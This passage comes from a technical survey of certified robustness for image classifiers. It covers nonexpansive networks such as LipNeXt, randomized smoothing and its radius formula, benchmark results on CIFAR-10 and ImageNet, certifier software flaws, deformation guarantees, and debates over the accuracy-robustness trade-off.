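*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses an even simpler function, which takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the others unchanged. The absolute value is the modulus of a scattering network, applied to real numbers. MaxMin is equivalent, up to a rotation of the channels, to taking the absolute value of half of them.

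LipNeXt also has no trained spatial filters. A small filter with one input channel and one output channel preserves all distances only if it has a single nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1, and such a filter only shifts the image. (A Parseval filter bank avoids this restriction by producing several outputs from each channel.) Each LipNeXt block therefore mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts a quarter of them by one pixel in various directions, mixes again and applies the absolute value. Without the shifts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0 to 62.2 percent. LipNeXt resembles the fixed-wavelet networks of Guth and colleagues, which also train only the channel mixing and the classifier, but it keeps its mixing matrices orthogonal.

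To do so, Hu and colleagues multiply each matrix by a small rotation at every training step. They approximate the rotation with a few terms of a series and correct the accumulated error after each pass through the data. This takes much less computation than Fourier transforms and let them train networks with up to two billion weights.

### Training for margin

A small Lipschitz constant is useful only with a large margin. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer ResNet has a margin of 10.2, but a change to the image of norm 0.07 can reduce it to zero. A nonexpansive network has a certified radius of 0.24 around the same image.

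Training cannot enlarge the margins of a nonexpansive network by scaling up its last weights. If the whole map from image to scores is nonexpansive, the certified radius is the margin divided by √2. The distance between two images of different classes limits the sum of their certified radii, so training can only divide a limited amount of margin among the images.

The usual loss keeps falling as the correct class's score rises, but the decrease soon becomes very small. A common remedy is to subtract √2 ε from the correct class's score during training. The correct class then ties with the runner-up when the certified radius is exactly ε, and training continues to widen the margin until the radius exceeds ε. Lai and colleagues also multiply the loss by (1 − p)^β, where p is the probability that the network gives the correct class after this subtraction. With β = 2, an image with p = 0.9 has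 its loss multiplied by 0.01 and one with p = 0.5 by 0.25, so training concentrates on images whose margins are still small. On CIFAR-100, an image collection with 100 classes, their loss raised the median certified radius from 0.258 to 0.284.

More training images also raise certified accuracy. Prach and Lampert, as cited by Brau and colleagues, found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about five percentage points. Recent networks therefore train partly on images from generative models. Generated images raised the certified accuracy of a LipNeXt model with 256 million weights from 73.2 to 79.2 percent at a radius of 0.14.

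### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing starts from any classifier, with no limit on its Lipschitz constant. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value, records the classifier's answer, and repeats this many times. The smoothed classifier gives the most frequent answer. Let p_A be the probability of that answer and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change to the image of norm below

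R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the smoothed answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard Gaussian variable falls with probability p. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, and the radius is 0.64.

The proof looks for the worst classifier that is consistent with the vote. Changing the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. With two classes, the vote falls fastest if the classifier's boundary is a flat surface perpendicular to δ, and p_A then drops to

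Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which equals R when p_B = 1 − p_A. Cohen and colleagues also show that a larger radius can't be certified from the two probabilities alone, because for any larger change, some classifier with the same probabilities would give a different answer.

Smoothing itself imposes a Lipschitz constant. Averaging over the noise blurs the classifier across neighbouring images, much as a scattering network blurs its feature maps across neighbouring positions. Brau and colleagues point out that Φ⁻¹ of a class's vote share, as a function of the image, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any underlying classifier.

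In practice p_A has to be estimated from a finite sample. If 9,000 of 10,000 noisy copies receive the same answer, we can be 99.9 percent sure that p_A is at least 0.890, which lowers the radius from 0.64 to 0.61. If 90 of 100 do, the lower limit is about 0.775 and the radius is 0.38. Even if all 10,000 copies receive the same answer, the certified radius cannot exceed 3.2σ, or 1.6 in this example. Larger radii need more noise, which makes the images harder to recognize.

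Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, reduced this difficulty by cleaning each noisy copy with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. An ordinary pretrained classifier then labels the cleaned copy. Their ImageNet classifier certified 71.1 percent of photographs at a radius of 0.5, compared with 49 percent for Cohen and colleagues in 2019. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, noticed that the diffusion model estimates some of the noise incorrectly, so the cleaned images differ from those the classifier was trained on. They searched for noise that causes harmful errors of this kind and trained the classifier on the resulting images.

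### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The table gives percentages of test images, whose pixel values are scaled between 0 and 1. Certified accuracy counts only images that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated size.

| Images | Method | Source | Accuracy without attack | Radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Unconstrained transformer | Carlini and colleagues | 97.9 | – | – |
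| CIFAR-10 | Nonexpansive layers | Hu and colleagues | 92.7 | 0.14 | 81.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same network | Hu and colleagues | 92.7 | 0.42 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing | Carlini and colleagues | 91.2 | 0.25 | 79.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing | Carlini and colleagues | 91.2 | 0.5 | 65.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing | Hedayatnia and colleagues | 75.2 | 1 | 46.6 |
| ImageNet | Unconstrained transformer | Carlini and colleagues | 88.6 | – | – |
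| ImageNet | Nonexpansive layers | Hu and colleagues | 57.0 | 0.14 | 41.2 |
| ImageNet | Nonexpansive layers, trained for radius 1 | Hu and colleagues | 41.0 | 1 | 22.4 |
| ImageNet | Smoothing | Carlini and colleagues | 82.8 | 0.5 | 71.1 |
| ImageNet | Smoothing | Hedayatnia and colleagues | 79 | 0.5 | 74 |
| ImageNet | Smoothing | Hedayatnia and colleagues | 79 | 1 | 64 |

These radii are small. On CIFAR-10, 0.14 is about a twelfth of the distance the usual attack can reach. On ImageNet, a change of norm 1 can move only a thousand pixel values by 8 levels each.

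On CIFAR-10, the best nonexpansive network is only about 5 points less accurate than an unconstrained transformer. The gap has narrowed quickly since 2021, when a nonexpansive network that Hu and colleagues list reached 74.6 percent accuracy, with 61.4 percent certified at a radius of 0.14. On ImageNet the gap is still more than 30 points, and the best nonexpansive network is about as accurate as AlexNet was in 2012. Doubling that network from one to two billion weights raised its accuracy by about one point.

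Smoothing does better on both collections. On CIFAR-10 it certifies more images at a radius of 0.5 than LipNeXt does at 0.42, although Carlini and colleagues' classifier had the advantage of being pretrained on a large collection of other photographs. On ImageNet at radius 1, smoothing certifies more than twice as many images as LipNeXt. The highest ImageNet figures are uncertain because Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 photographs, which gives the 74 percent figure a standard error of more than 4 percentage points. Carlini and colleagues tested 1,000 and certified 54.3 percent at radius 1.

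Smoothing needs far more computation than a nonexpansive network, which needs only one run per photograph. According to *RRISE* (2026), Cohen and colleagues' procedure uses up to 100,000 noisy copies of each photograph and would take over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor for the 50,000 ImageNet test photographs. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) reports 53 seconds per photograph for a faster version. A nonexpansive network's certificate also holds with certainty, whereas each smoothing certificate usually has up to a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong, which allows about ten wrong certificates in 10,000 images.

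Smoothing has an advantage partly because it can use a better classifier. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) isolates the quality of the certificate by applying smoothing and the Lipschitz method to the same nonexpansive network, which labels every pixel of a photograph. Smoothing needed more than 1,000 noisy copies to give a better certificate than the Lipschitz method, and it then took about 2,000 times as long. With an unconstrained network, smoothing could do better with just 120 copies, so its lead at that number must come from the more accurate network.

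The average certified radius, which many papers use to rank training methods for randomized smoothing, is easy to misread. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) prove in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that a trivial classifier can make it arbitrarily large. A classifier that always answers "cat" has an unlimited radius on every picture of a cat, so its average is infinite even if the classifier gets 90 percent of the images wrong. They also found that existing training methods raise the average while making networks less robust on hard images.

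The other is certified accuracy for a different measure of distance. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 76.1 percent on CIFAR-10 at radius 3, but it measures a change by the sum of the absolute changes to all values. That sum is never smaller than the Euclidean norm, so a radius of 3 covers much less than it would in the table above. The method also passes the noise through a linear approximation of the network, so its certificate holds for the network itself only if the approximation error has a proved bound.

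### When the software breaks the proof

The theorems assume exact real numbers, but computers round them. A program can also implement a correct theorem wrongly. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in GloRo, a well-known certifier for networks with bounded Lipschitz constants. In one demonstration, GloRo certified a network as robust on 98.42 percent of the MNIST test digits at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded on far more digits than that percentage allows.

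The power method, the standard way to compute a spectral norm, is a common source of error. It repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and approaches the true norm from below, so stopping early gives a Lipschitz constant that is too small and a certified radius that is too large. Other methods avoid this error by approaching the norm from above. LipNeXt trains in low-precision arithmetic, so its certificates also depend on how closely the stored matrices match orthogonal ones.

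The fixed filters of a scattering network are easier to check, because their designer needs to compute the Littlewood–Paley sum only once and can do so in high precision.

### Guarantees against deformations

A nonexpansive network can still be sensitive to deformations, because its trained layers can combine into filters with narrow frequency bands. Nonexpansive layers remove the main weakness of Bietti and Mairal's bound for ReLU networks, since the product of the layer norms is then at most 1. But the bound also requires a blur in every layer, and blurring discards energy that designers of nonexpansive networks try to preserve. LipNeXt shifts its channels without blurring them, so the bound does not cover it.

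Smoothing adapts more easily because its proof works for any number or list of numbers to which we can add Gaussian noise. For rotations, we rotate the image by random angles instead of adding noise to the pixels. If the angles have a standard deviation of 10 degrees and 90 percent of the rotated copies get the same answer, the formula gives a radius of 10 × 1.28 = 12.8 degrees. The same method works for scalings and shifts. *DeformRS* (2021) extends it to general displacement fields.

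The argument depends on two successive rotations being equal to a single rotation by the sum of their angles. On a pixel grid this is only approximately true, because each rotation interpolates between pixels. The 12.8 degrees therefore strictly apply only to a single rotation of the original image by the combined angle, whereas in use the classifier receives an already rotated image and rotates it again.

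Adding independent noise to each pixel's position is a poor way to certify broad, smooth deformations. Suppose we move each of the 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 picture independently, with a standard deviation of half a pixel in each direction, and 90 percent of the copies get the same answer. The radius is again 0.64, but it now limits the norm of the whole displacement field, so it would allow a single pixel to move by 0.64 pixels or the entire picture to shift by 0.64/32 = 0.02 pixels. It would be better to describe the deformation by a few coefficients, such as the eight in the smoothest deformations of Petrini and colleagues, and add the noise to those.

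Mallat's theorem covers every image and every sufficiently smooth deformation, but its constant is unknown, so it gives no radius for any particular image. Smoothing gives a radius, in degrees or pixels, within which the classifier's answer stays the same. But this guarantee covers only the family of deformations that we sampled, requires thousands of runs of the network for each image, and has a small chance of being wrong. The underlying Lipschitz bound of 1/σ holds for all images, so only the estimate of the vote has to be repeated for each one.

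A third approach checks an ordinary network for one image and one range of transformations, with no chance of error from sampling. As an image rotates from 0 to 5 degrees, the brightness of each pixel follows a curve. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) encloses these curves between straight segments. It fits the segments to samples of the curve, then uses a Lipschitz constant to bound the gap between curve and segment at angles that were not sampled. If the gap changes by at most 20 brightness levels per degree and the samples are 0.1 degrees apart, the gap can exceed its sampled values by at most one level. A verification program then checks whether any image within these limits would change the network's answer.

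Their method settled up to 32 percent more test cases on MNIST and CIFAR-10 than earlier methods. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) made such checks tighter and faster with graphics processors, for uses such as aviation. But checking a ReLU network exactly is NP-complete, so practical verifiers use approximations and may fail to certify an image that is robust.

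### Is the loss of accuracy unavoidable?

All these guarantees currently cost some accuracy. Researchers disagree on whether that follows from the task itself or from the way we train networks.

In 2018 Tsipras and colleagues constructed a classification task in which accuracy and robustness necessarily conflict. The label is 1 or −1. One input value equals the label 95 percent of the time. Ten thousand other values are each 0.03 times the label, plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. Each of these is almost useless alone, but their average has a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9 percent of the time. An adversary who can change every value by 0.06 can shift that mean to −0.03 times the label, which makes the sign of the average almost always wrong. The same change is too small to flip the sign of the first value, so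 a classifier that uses only that value keeps its 95 percent accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with 99 percent ordinary accuracy on this task has at most 19 percent accuracy under attack.

The proof depends on the adversary's ability to make the weak values of one class look exactly like those of the other. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that real images are different. On standard image collections, the closest pictures from different classes are several times further apart than the changes that robustness tests allow. The paper proves that no conflict need exist in such a case. If every image of one class is at least 2r from every image of the other, let

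f(x) = (distance from x to class B − distance from x to class A) / 2r.

Each distance changes by at most as much as x moves, so f has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r. An image within r of class A is at least r from class B, so f has the right sign there. The classifier is therefore perfectly accurate and robust up to r.

This proves that a good classifier exists, but not that training can find it. The formula uses the distance to every possible image of a class, including images outside the training set. Computed from the training images alone, it becomes a nearest-neighbour rule, which classifies photographs poorly.

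The Lipschitz constraint itself does not rule out any decision boundary, as *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) argues for nonexpansive networks. Dividing a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant makes it nonexpansive without changing any decision. The signed distance to any boundary is also a nonexpansive function, and it certifies the largest possible radius at every point. Brau and colleagues report proofs that some nonexpansive architectures can approximate every nonexpansive function with a single output. The question is open for functions with several outputs, such as classifiers with many classes. *Pay attention to your loss* lists the difficulty of training as a limitation.

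The ImageNet results of Hu and colleagues are consistent with the view that the constraint alone does not explain the loss of accuracy. They trained two nonexpansive models with the same architecture on the same photographs. The model trained for a radius of 0.14 is 57.0 percent accurate, and the one trained for a radius of 1 is 41.0 percent accurate. The second model could represent the first one's decisions, so its lower accuracy comes from the demand for larger margins. These results show a trade-off for one design and one training set, and more data or a better design might reduce it.

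In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), Bubeck and Sellke show that fitting noisy data smoothly requires a larger network. They consider n training examples, each with d input values and a label that contains some random noise. If a network with p adjustable weights fits the training labels more closely than the noise should allow, its Lipschitz constant must be at least roughly √(nd/p). About n weights are usually enough to fit n labels, but the constant is then at least roughly √d. A smooth fit needs about nd weights, d times as many.

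The argument counts functions. To fit the noise, a function has to vary in step with it across the training examples. Bubeck and Sellke assume that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, a property of Gaussian data and of points spread evenly over a sphere, among others. In high dimension, it implies that a function with a small Lipschitz constant L is nearly constant over most inputs. The probability that one such function matches the noise to a degree ε by chance is then at most about

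2 exp(−ε²nd / (10⁴ c L²)),

where the number c describes the input distribution. A network with p weights can represent roughly e^p different functions, up to a logarithmic factor in the exponent. For one of them to succeed, p must be about as large as ε²nd/(10⁴ c L²), and solving for L gives the law.

The law of robustness describes how the required network size grows, but it does not prove that any present network is too small. ImageNet has 1.28 million training photographs of about 150,000 values each, so nd is about 190 billion. The largest LipNeXt model has 2 billion weights, which makes √(nd/p) about 10. That value alone would suggest that the model is too small for a smooth fit, but the proved constants are much weaker. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) gives an explicit version in which the square root is multiplied by ε/512. Since ε is at most 1, the guaranteed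 minimum for L is about 0.02 when c = 1, even ignoring the logarithmic factor. The theorem also measures distances on a scale where a typical input has norm about 1, and on that scale a network with constant 1 in pixel units has a constant well above 1.

Photographs may not satisfy isoperimetry either, although *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves related results without it. The condition on noise matters more for the dispute. If every image has one correct label and the classes are well separated, there is no noise to fit, so the law places no limit on a smooth classifier. If some labels are partly random, as with a photograph that shows both a dog and a ball, the law applies only to networks that fit those examples.
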